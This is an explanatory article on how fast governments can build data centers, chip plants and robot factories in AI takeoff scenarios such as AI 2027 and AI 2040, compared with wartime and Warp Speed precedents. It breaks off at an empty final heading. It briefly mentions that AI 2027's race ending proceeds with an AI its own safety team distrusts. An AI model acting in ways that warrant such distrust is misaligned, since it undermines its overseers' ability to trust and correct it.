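# State Execution Capacity in AI Scenario Forecasts

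## What state execution capacity is and how it can be measured

State execution capacity is a government's ability to get a physical project finished on time, whether by building it, paying for it or removing obstacles to it. It matters to AI forecasting because many scenarios of AI takeoff, the period when AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it, have governments open factories, power plants and guarded data centers very quickly. In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the United States and China in mid-2028 set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and the usual red tape does not apply. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. By contrast, construction of Berlin's new airport began in 2006 with an opening planned for 2011, and the terminal did not open until October 2020.

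Berlin's airport is a useful case because execution was almost all that was missing. The owners, the federal government and the states of Berlin and Brandenburg, wanted the airport and kept paying as the cost climbed. A federal court had cleared the plans before work began. The delay was mostly due to a fire-protection system that did not work, which forced the airport company to call off a planned opening in June 2012 with less than four weeks to go. The nine-year delay doesn't refute the scenario, because the fictional zones have a superintelligence directing the work and the airport company did not.

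Execution capacity is separate from political will, legal authority and money. The distinction matters more in AI scenarios than in ordinary politics, because a government that believes it is losing a race to superintelligence could plausibly find the will overnight, and the legal authority and money within weeks. Training electricians and manufacturing power transformers would take longer, and a scenario that includes only will, authority and money omits these slower steps.

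### Deciding and carrying out

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power, and political scientists still use the distinction. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power. Mann compares him to the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded, but only if they are within reach. By contrast, elected leaders today can't openly expropriate their enemies, but they can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within the day.

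Mann distinguishes four types of state by whether they are high or low on each scale. Feudal states are low on both. Imperial states, such as Rome, are high only on despotic power, and modern democracies, which Mann calls bureaucratic, are high only on reach. Authoritarian states are high on both, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to this type. Mann thinks those two probably gave up some reach to gain despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point in a parenthetical remark in a theoretical essay, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. If it is right, it counts against the common assumption that a government free to give orders will also build faster.

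Waiving red tape in a special zone increases despotic power. It takes away other people's chance to object, which saves time where objections caused the delay, but it doesn't supply more welders. Mann also points out that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy and fast transport, belong to societies in general and not to states in particular. In construction, for example, private contractors in most market economies own the cranes and employ the crews, so a government's execution capacity is largely the capacity of its construction industry, plus its own skill at hiring and directing that industry.

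### Why national indices don't help much

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) provides one of the broadest measures of state capacity. It defines state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, which are defense, internal order, basic infrastructure and its administration, and raising revenue. It deliberately excludes despotic power. The paper groups the abilities behind these functions into extractive capacity (collecting taxes), coercive capacity (controlling territory by force) and administrative capacity (having competent officials).

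Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman treat it as a hidden variable and infer it from 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015. In their final model, each indicator x for a given country and year equals c + λy + ε, where y is the country's hidden capacity that year, λ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, c is a constant and ε is noise. They also tried models with two or three hidden variables, each meant to capture a different kind of capacity, but only the single-variable model converged consistently, so each country gets one number a year.

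The indicators include tax revenue as a share of GDP, soldiers and police officers per thousand people, the frequency of censuses and the age of the state. None of them measures how long anything took to build. Hanson and Sigman had a good reason to be wary of outcomes such as school enrollment: a state may do badly on schools because it never made them a priority, and a low score would then reflect a choice rather than an inability. *State capacity*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, similarly argues that if capacity is the strength of the link between what a state intends and what happens, scholars should study the inputs that strengthen the link rather than treat outcomes as capacity itself. This approach is sensible for comparing 160 countries over half a century, but it excludes what a forecaster may want to predict, such as when a factory will open.

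An index that did include construction times would still average over a whole country, and those times vary hugely within a country. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and less than two years after Berlin's long-delayed airport opened, Germany began work on a jetty at Wilhelmshaven for its first floating terminal for imported liquefied gas. The gas terminal opened that December. The German state had changed little since the airport opened, but the government was in a hurry and had passed a special law. Probably just as important, it was building a jetty with a ship moored to it instead of an airport terminal full of custom-made systems.

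The better unit is the single project, with four dates: the decision, the start of work, first operation and full output. From these a forecaster can calculate the duration (decision to operation) and, given the promised date, the slippage (how far the project missed it). A takeoff scenario needs duration, because its timeline runs forward from the decision to build. Slippage gets more attention in the press, but a padded schedule can make a slow project look punctual. Enough durations for one type of project give a base rate. Hanson and Sigman's worry about priorities applies here too, since a project may have been slow only because nobody was hurrying. The most informative cases are therefore projects that a government badly wanted and was willing to pay to speed up.

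### Building, paying and clearing the path

A government that wants a factory built can use its own engineers and crews, pay others to build it through contracts, loans or subsidies, or remove obstacles by granting or waiving permits and ordering suppliers to serve the project first. Most large projects combine the three, but each has a different limit. Direct building is limited by the size of the government's own workforce. Spending works as long as some firm has spare capacity to sell, and beyond that point it mainly raises prices. Permits and priority orders help only if the project was held up by a rule or by its place in a queue.

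In a small recent example of paying, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million to restart one refinery and expand others (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). It did so under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law for steering private industry toward national defense. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Title III of the 1950 act covers payment through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title I covers priority, letting the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them first after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

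Title I works through ratings on purchase orders. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules sets two levels. Orders rated DX take priority over orders rated DO, and DO orders take priority over unrated ones. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) gives the details. A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can put the same rating on its own orders to American suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

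A priority rating moves a buyer up the queue but doesn't make the factory work faster. According to a one-page guide for industry on the website of NDIA, a defense industry association, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, while very few programs get DX. An AI project with a DO rating would therefore go ahead of commercial customers but have the same priority as most defense contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the system covers foreign-owned companies located in the United States but has no legal authority abroad, which limits its usefulness for chip factories that need lithography machines from the Netherlands.

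The act is also narrower and less secure than its reputation suggests. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the original powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages expire in 1953, and that the act itself lapsed in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August draft of a stopgap law, alongside other renewals that last only until December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the President signed the stopgap in early September. A longer renewal, which a House committee approved 41 to 0, would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The President can declare a national emergency, so this limit would probably not slow a determined White House much.

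*Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) credits the act with filling gaps in particular emergencies but finds "mixed results" in strengthening the defense industry for the long run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government might use the act to compel AI companies to accept its contracts and to control who gets computing power, but notes that the feasibility of this is contested. Using the act this way would redirect existing chips but not add to the supply, which requires construction.

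### The life of a project and its critical path

A large project goes through roughly five overlapping stages. Approval covers permits, land and the right to connect to the grid. Design produces drawings that a contractor can price. Construction is the building work on site. Equipment means the big items that specialist factories make to order, such as transformers, turbines and chipmaking tools. A sensible developer orders these long before the building is ready. Commissioning is the testing of all the systems together, until inspectors accept the result and output rises to its full level. Berlin's airport terminal was nearly complete in 2012 but failed at commissioning, and the repairs sent much of it back into design and construction.

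A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Speeding up a step outside that chain does not make the project finish sooner. In a hypothetical data center project whose design is already settled, approval takes 9 months and construction another 15, so the building is ready after 24 months. The transformers, ordered on the first day, take 30 months to arrive. Commissioning needs both the building and the transformers and takes 4 months, so the data center opens after 34 months.

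Suppose the government puts the site in a special zone and abolishes the approval stage. The building is ready 9 months sooner, but the data center still opens in month 34 because the transformers arrive no earlier. If instead a priority order halves the wait for transformers to 15 months, the building is finished last and the data center opens in month 28. Doing both brings the opening forward to month 19. The waiver therefore saves 9 months, but only when combined with the priority order. This is one reason people who have watched different projects disagree so much about whether permits are the problem.

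### What building speed does to a forecast

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forecasters ask conditional questions about how a trajectory changes under different strategies or levels of investment, and that independent groups stress-test the core assumptions of takeoff models. Construction speed suits both exercises because a modest change in it can reverse a forecast's result.

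In late 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, the leading Chinese lab is about three months behind its American rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American lab has a superintelligence in January and the Chinese lab in April, and that each country then needs new factories to turn it into weapons or robots. If both take 12 months to build them, the United States finishes three months before China. If China takes 12 months and the United States takes 24, China finishes nine months before the United States, even though the gap between the labs is the same. A forecaster who debates whether the software gap is two months or four but doesn't estimate construction time is probably focusing on the smaller factor.

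How much state execution capacity matters depends on the kind of takeoff. In a software-only takeoff, where progress comes mostly from better algorithms on existing chips, the decisive events could be over before any construction begins, and construction times would affect only what came afterwards. The more a scenario relies on new chips, new power supply or robots, the more its dates depend on how fast these can be built.

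## What AI scenarios assume governments can build

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known takeoff scenario, requires new data centers from the start and new factories by the end. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, until October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that its own safety team distrusts. In the slowdown ending, it shuts that AI down and builds a safer one. Governments build or commandeer things in both endings, but the construction times are mostly in footnotes or have to be worked out from the chapter dates.

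### The government projects in AI 2027

China is the first government to build in the scenario. In mid-2026 its leadership starts to nationalize AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center, offices and secure housing for researchers. In the same chapter the zone already has enough power capacity for the world's largest single computing cluster, though the chips to fill it are at least a year away. By February 2027 the zone has the computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia AI chip that forecasters use as a unit, and draws 2 gigawatts (GW), about the output of two large reactors. By August it has 5 million H100-equivalents and draws 4 GW. China therefore goes from the decision to a 2 GW data center in about eight months and doubles its power draw in another six.

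Putting the data center at a nuclear plant makes the construction schedule easier to believe, because most of the reactors and power lines, which take longest to build, exist before the scenario begins. The buildings, cooling and electrical equipment still have to be built, and the scenario gives no construction time for any of them. It also doesn't identify the customers who lose the 4 GW the plant used to supply. The dates imply a building speed, but the only delay Kokotajlo and colleagues describe is the wait for chips.

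In AI 2027, the American government builds almost nothing before 2028. The Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract has the top priority rating, DX, but bureaucracy and procurement still slow integration. The delay is realistic, because it is inside the department and the rating only speeds up suppliers. Nobody in the scenario uses the rating to get anything built.

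Security improves quickly and mostly without construction. The research institute RAND grades AI developers from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker they can withstand. OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by mid-2026, but China steals its best model in February 2027. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In May, everyone who works on the models gets two months to obtain a security clearance, which the government expedites. By June, OpenBrain has closed enough high-bandwidth connections that a similar theft would take more than three months. In the slowdown ending, security reaches SL4 to SL5 by December.

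These measures are staff, paperwork and network changes. In May 2027 OpenBrain's employees still work in a San Francisco office and share homes with people from rival companies. DeepCent's researchers get a guarded compound, but the American side gets nearly to the top of RAND's scale within ten months of the theft without building a comparable site. This part of the story includes no construction time for secure buildings.

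In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the largest American intervention of 2027 transfers existing computers to a new owner. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. AI 2027 does allow for some physical obstacles. The United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the scenario leaves 20 points of that out of the transfer because it is scattered among small clusters, doing critical work, or too hard to bring up to the security standard.

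Large-scale construction begins in 2028 in both endings, but at different times. In the race ending, special economic zones open in mid-2028 and are making a million robots a month by December. In the slowdown ending, both countries announce their zones in February, and by mid-year robot production is on course to reach the same rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in this passage that "the bottleneck is physical", because an AI can design a robot at superhuman speed but somebody still has to buy, assemble and transport the equipment that makes it.

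AI 2027 notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month and estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. But at one robot per car, the scenario's million robots a month would take the capacity of the whole American car industry. The other 900,000 have to come from further conversions, smaller robots, better production methods or new plants, and the scenario doesn't give the proportions. A humanoid robot weighs much less than a car, which helps, but car plants mostly don't make the small motors and precision gears that robots need.

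The zones get around two of the usual obstacles to building, a shortage of skilled workers and regulation. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for very high pay, and the AI tells each of them what to do through a phone or augmented-reality glasses. Governments waive regulation in the zones, but not everywhere. In the same chapter of the race ending, new medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration at a speed that the scenario calls "excruciatingly slow". The scenario therefore assumes that governments drop rules where an arms race gives them a reason to, and that building speeds up when they do.

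Proposals for real zones focus more on electricity. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the American energy system as not ready for AI clusters of several gigawatts. AI chips are so expensive and scarce that their owners need to run them around the clock, which requires power plants that can do the same.

### The fivefold assumption

The only explicit figure for how fast the zones are built is in a footnote to an appendix on the possible growth rate of a robot economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the build-out to the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In their story, a million superintelligences manage a similar conversion, which goes about five times faster. They call this a "reasonable guess" that takes bottlenecks into account, and add that they are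 very uncertain.

The appendix assumes a fivefold speedup but doesn't give a starting figure. If a plant took a hypothetical ten months to convert in 1942, the zones would convert it in two. The speedup also applies to the conversion as a whole, without separate figures for design, equipment and commissioning, which makes it a stronger assumption than it looks. If four of those ten months were spent waiting for machine tools, and superintelligent managers could not shorten the wait, the conversion would still take about five months even if everything else went five times faster.

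The argument for the guess is mostly about management. The AIs would be on video calls with workers, telling them which piece to install where, while talking to every supplier and tracking every delivery. As a precedent, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this "with a massive grain of salt" and write that they would otherwise project much faster growth. One reason to discount the remark is that Nvidia sells the chips for such data centers.

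The appendix then considers how quickly robot factories could reproduce themselves. Its main evidence is that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 750,000 cars a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare its floor area with the Empire State Building's and estimate that the factory weighs well under a million tons. They also note that plants and insects can double in weeks. In their scenario, economic growth accelerates about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years, which would cut the economy's doubling time from twenty years to about eight months.

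The comparison by weight is weaker than it seems. A car factory assembles parts that come from steel mills, foundries and chip plants, and the calculation leaves out the weight of those facilities. A factory that reproduces itself also has to make machine tools, which are harder to make per ton than cars. The figure is useful as a rough upper limit on how fast material can move through a plant, but it is little help in estimating how long the plant takes to build.

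### Chips and power in the compute forecast

For the years before the zones, the physical side of the story depends on a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects the world's stock of AI chips and the electricity they need:

| End of year | AI chips in H100-equivalents | Power for AI data centers | Spending on AI data centers that year |
|---|---|---|---|
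| 2024 | 8.5 million | 9 GW | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW | $600 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW | $1 trillion |

The chip figures combine two growth rates. Each year, chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful, continuing a historical trend, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these multiply the stock by about 2.25 a year.

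Dean bases the figure of 1.65 on the scarcest steps in AI chip production. At first these are advanced packaging, which connects the processor to its memory, and making the high-bandwidth memory itself. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, then divides by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which gives roughly 1.65. Silicon wafers are not a limit at first. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3 percent of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and the share would stay below about 40 percent in 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. After 2027 wafers do become a limit, and growth in chip production slows to about 1.25 times a year. The time it takes to build a chip factory would therefore start to matter in 2028, when the scenario's governments open their zones.

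In this forecast, Dean calculates electricity demand by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs, and electricity supply is never a limit. The 60 million H100-equivalents made in 2027 need 550 watts each, or 33 GW in total, which is exactly the increase from 29 to 62 GW in the table. The written forecast has no term for permits, the wait for a grid connection or data center construction, so it effectively assumes that every chip is installed in a data center with power in the year it is made.

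Dean compares the demand with the size of the American power system. By December 2027, AI data centers in the United States draw about 50 GW, or around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity, which rises from 1,280 to 1,350 GW. It is more informative to compare the growth in AI demand with that 70 GW increase in capacity. If the United States had the same share of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2024 as Dean gives it for 2027, its AI demand would grow by roughly 40 GW, well over half of the new capacity.

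Even that comparison is generous, because capacity is the maximum output. Solar farms produce far less than their capacity on average, and AI data centers run day and night. Older plants with spare output could cover some of the difference outside peak hours. Whether they could cover enough depends on conditions in particular regions and on particular power lines, which a national total doesn't show.

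A rough calculation shows how much the missing term could matter. The 2027 figures imply about 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If the United States connected only 30 of its 50 GW on time, about 32 million H100-equivalents would sit idle, and the world's working stock would be 68 million instead of 100 million. At the table's 2027 growth rate, that is a delay of about five months, all of it on the American side. This is longer than DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain in late 2027.

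### How the physical forecasts have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they had forecast were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that growth in computing power was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. Their best guess, though they were very unsure, was that nobody had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

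Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they don't think computing power is as central to tracking AI progress. These seven predictions are the relevant ones for forecasting construction, and their results are encouraging for the forecast's chip model over its first nine months. They are much weaker evidence about building speed, because the forecast came out in April 2025 and most of the large data centers that opened that year were presumably already under construction or on order. The grading also ends before mid-2026, when the first government project in the story begins.

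If AI software advances more slowly than the scenario assumes but hardware stays on schedule, builders have more time. At 65 percent of the original pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo move this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. In either case, a government would have at least several more months to prepare than in the scenario, and the takeoff could begin with more chips and power plants already in place.

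Spending has since outpaced the forecast. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, and that companies and governments worldwide would put almost $1 trillion into data centers. Dean forecast $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion only for 2027. The categories don't match exactly, but spending seems to be running most of a year early.

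Some of the extra money may be paying for higher prices, so it doesn't show that the gigawatts are also ahead of schedule. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening in the United States, although projects there still move faster than in most other countries. The compute forecast leaves out grid capacity and permits, so its accuracy in 2025 is weak evidence for 2027, when the forecast annual addition is more than five times as large.

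### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, an earlier forecast that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published as an essay in June 2024, gave construction a bigger part. It extrapolated to a single trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, which would draw 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production at the time. Aschenbrenner thought power would probably be the tightest supply-side constraint, and that natural gas could provide it in time if the government cut through permitting and power line regulations.

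Aschenbrenner also expected the government to take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, in something like a new Manhattan Project. The core researchers would move to a secure location, and the giant computing cluster would go up at record speed. The essay is explicit about what slows construction down, but much less so about how long construction takes once the government has removed those obstacles. It relies on national urgency to produce the record speed.

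*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of the major predictions in the essay *Situational Awareness* as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The essay's boldest claim about building, a 100 GW cluster, is still untested because the cluster isn't due until about 2030.

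### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a much larger role than *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same team. It presents Plan A, which is a recommendation, not a prediction. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to hold back AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the agreement works. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips, expecting to find 98.5 percent of them. All of these chips go to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. In the 2030s, the governments confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones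 that all parties monitor.

The one to two years specified for the monitoring technology may determine how soon the plan can take effect. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the President decides on the plan in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If work on the monitoring technology began only with the President's decision, it would finish between 2029 and 2031, which could be too late to prevent a superintelligence in 2030. Starting earlier would be relatively cheap, since the summary puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars.

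How much construction is needed depends on what relocating the chips means. The world's AI chips are projected to need 62 GW of data centers at the end of 2027, and building that much again would be as big a job as the original boom. But about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This suggests that most chips could stay where they are and be inspected and monitored there. If so, the first stage of Plan A would require states to build less than it seems to.

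The plan's later stages would require much more of governments. The United States might build new data centers in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries, and that data centers exposed in this way could tempt a rival to strike or seize them first. A data center of several gigawatts in Mongolia would probably need its own power plants and supply routes, and the builders would depend on permits from the Mongolian government.

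According to another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible but barely covers how the parties would make decisions. This matters for construction too, because someone would have to decide how many data centers to build each year and whose equipment comes first.

Plan A also uses tradable caps on computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. In the scenario, growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. A cap matters only if the economy would otherwise grow faster, so even this cautious plan assumes that robots and AIs could soon double the world's output within a year. That implies very fast construction, but the assumption is expressed as a growth rate, not as the time needed to build any particular project.

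### How explicit the scenarios are

By contrast, a scenario posted on an online forum assumes that new chip foundries take more than four years to build. A government that orders one in 2026 would then get no chips from it before 2030, so any takeoff that finishes earlier would have to rely on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction. The table compares this assumption with those in the other scenarios.

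| Scenario | Physical task | Time | Is building speed explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: Tianwan | Data center at an existing nuclear plant | About 8 months to reach 2 GW | Implied by the dates |
| AI 2027: American security | Protection against foreign states | About 10 months from the theft to SL4–SL5 | Absent for secure buildings |
| AI 2027: special zones | Conversion and construction of robot factories | 4 to 6 months to a million robots a month | Explicit, as a guess of five times wartime speed |
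| Dean | Chips and the data centers to house them | Yearly totals to 2027 | Explicit for chip production, absent for permits and grid connection |
| Situational Awareness | A 100 GW cluster and a secure research site | By about 2030 | Explicit about obstacles, implied for duration |
| AI 2040 | Audited data centers, then monitored zones | 1 to 2 years for the monitoring technology | Explicit for monitoring, implied for construction |
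| Forum scenario | New chip foundries | More than 4 years | Explicit |

A forecaster can't average the explicit figures into one estimate of state execution capacity, because they cover very different things. The four-year figure applies to a new foundry without superintelligent help, while the fivefold speedup applies to converting existing factories with that help, so they could both be right.

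### How likely a government-led project is

Execution capacity matters most if a government leads the work, and forecasters disagree about how much control a government would take. In AI 2027, the President sees a memo in February 2027 with options up to full nationalization, but holds back after advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalization would ruin a successful company. In October, the government gets seats on OpenBrain's oversight committee. In the slowdown ending, the government goes further and shares control with company executives, which AI 2027 calls soft nationalization. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to a national project, with private companies still doing much of the work.

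Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan A, several private companies go on developing AI, and each government regulates its own. An American project to beat China would not count toward that estimate, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a government-led project. A reader commenting on the announcement of AI 2040 argues that the missing scenario is a plain government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter thinks the legal authority for a takeover already exists and the political motives are strong.

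The label given to government involvement affects construction less than the government's powers and requirements do. An oversight committee can direct a company's research without helping it obtain electrical transformers. A government that owns the project can give the project's orders priority, but it will probably also want equipment it trusts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would involve, warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data center components, many of which an adversary could compromise for surveillance. A government-led project that refused those components would first have to find or create other suppliers, and it could build more slowly than a private company that buys whatever is available.

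## Wartime production and Operation Warp Speed

The strongest evidence that a government can build as fast as AI scenarios assume comes from two American emergencies. During the Second World War, the United States built bomber plants, shipyards and nuclear reactors on empty land and had each working in under two years. In 2020, Operation Warp Speed, led by the health and defense departments, helped get the first COVID-19 vaccines to the public seven months after the program began. Both efforts are famous because they succeeded, so they are better evidence of how fast a government can act than of how fast it usually does.

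| Project | Decision | Work begins | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bomber plant | Early 1941 | April 1941 | September 1942 | Spring 1944 |
| Liberty cargo ships | January 1941 | April 1941 | December 1941 | 1943 |
| Hanford B reactor | January 1943 | Summer 1943 | September 1944 | Early 1945 |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | Already under way | December 2020 | March 2021 or later |

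The wartime projects took roughly 11 to 20 months from decision to first output. Operation Warp Speed took seven months, largely because it didn't start with an empty site.

### Bombers, ships and plutonium

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is probably the best-known factory of the war, and it started so badly that critics called it "Will It Run?" In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, proposed making B-24 bombers on an assembly line, one an hour. Crews broke ground on farmland west of Detroit that April. Ford completed the first bomber it built entirely by itself 17 months later, and the plant finished only 56 by the end of 1942.

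Once the Willow Run plant was built, Ford had trouble running it. Ford had made hard steel dies for the B-24's parts, as it did for car bodies. These dies suit a design that stays fixed, but the Army kept changing the bomber. The plant also had little housing nearby, and because the government rationed gasoline and tires, many workers quit rather than commute. Ford recovered by moving some parts work to other plants, and the Army agreed to make many of its changes after the bombers left the line. The plant reached one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking.

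AI 2027 uses the wartime conversion of car factories as its precedent, but Ford built a new plant, Willow Run, to make heavy bombers because a car factory had no room to assemble them. Car companies did convert existing plants after the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. Much of what they made in those plants, such as engines, trucks and aircraft parts, was closer to their old products than a complete bomber was.

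Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels that American yards built to a modified British design. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from laying the keel to delivery. The average later fell to about 42 days, and at the peak in 1943 the yards finished about three ships a day. They built 2,710 in all. Several of the yards were new. Henry Kaiser's company started building a yard on the mudflats at Richmond, California, in December 1940 and laid its first keel there, for a similar British ship, about four months later.

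The shipyards got faster by welding large sections on the ground and lifting them into place, and by building the same design hundreds of times. The designers also chose an old type of piston steam engine, because the Navy needed nearly all the turbines and gears the country could make. They accepted a slower ship so that production would not have to wait for scarce parts.

In November 1942 one Richmond yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel. It had prepared huge sections beforehand, partly for publicity, and no yard kept up that pace. A forecaster would do better to use the 42-day average. Elon Musk's data center, which AI 2027 cites, was also built unusually fast, so typical data center construction times would be a better basis for a forecast.

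Building the ships so quickly lowered their quality. Many of the welded ships cracked, and a few broke in two. The steel turned brittle in cold water, and a welded hull had no riveted seams to stop a crack from spreading.

Hanford, in Washington State, is the most impressive of the three wartime cases because the technology barely existed. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago in December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium that produced at most 200 watts. Hanford's B reactor, which was meant to make plutonium for bombs, was designed to produce 250 million watts of heat. The Army approved the site in January 1943. Work began there in the summer, crews started on the reactor building in October, and the reactor first ran on September 26, 1944. Construction took 11 to 15 months, depending on which start date is used.

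Within a day or so the reactor shut down because a form of xenon, one of its waste products, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The contractor, DuPont, had built about 2,000 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 the physicists had asked for, and loading the extra ones solved the problem. Without them, the reactor might have needed a rebuild. It did not reach full power until early 1945.

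The Army chose Hanford partly because the site was on the Columbia River, which supplied cooling water, and close to a transmission line between two large hydroelectric dams that the government had built in the 1930s and early 1940s. The Army also moved about 1,500 residents off the land and stored the radioactive waste in tanks that later leaked, and the cleanup is still going on. The government's recent nuclear weapons plants have taken far longer to build than Hanford did.

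### What made the wartime plants possible

The government carried the financial risk of building war plants. Companies remembered being stuck with useless factories after the First World War, so in August 1940 the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for plants, owned them and leased them to manufacturers. Because the companies had no money at stake, they had no reason to wait and see how long the war would last. The corporation financed more than 2,000 projects, including Willow Run.

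The priority system for materials worked less smoothly. In 1941 and 1942 the military gave high ratings to so many orders that the ratings did little to determine who got materials first. A contractor could hold a top priority for steel and still not get any. The government solved this with a plan, fully in force from mid-1943, that divided the tonnage of steel, copper and aluminum among its agencies and required each agency to fit its orders within its share. The Defense Production Act's ratings also rank orders without rationing the total, so they could run into the same problem if the government used them on a large enough scale.

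The economy also had a lot of slack. Unemployment was around 15 percent in 1940, so the new plants could at first hire without taking workers from each other. Later the government freed up more people and metal by stopping production of cars and many other consumer goods, and by 1944 the military was using close to 40 percent of the country's output. An American government today could match the Defense Plant Corporation fairly easily, but matching the military's 1944 share of output would require raising defense spending, as a share of the economy, to roughly ten times its current level.

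Even so, the build-up was slower than people tend to remember. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 planes a year. American factories made about 48,000 in 1942 and did not pass 50,000 until 1943, when they made about 86,000. Even in total war, the government had to work out what was feasible. In 1942 economists at the War Production Board, including Simon Kuznets, calculated that the military's plans for 1943 required more than the economy could produce. The Army's supply chief was scornful, but the military chiefs cut the plans that autumn.

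### How Operation Warp Speed worked

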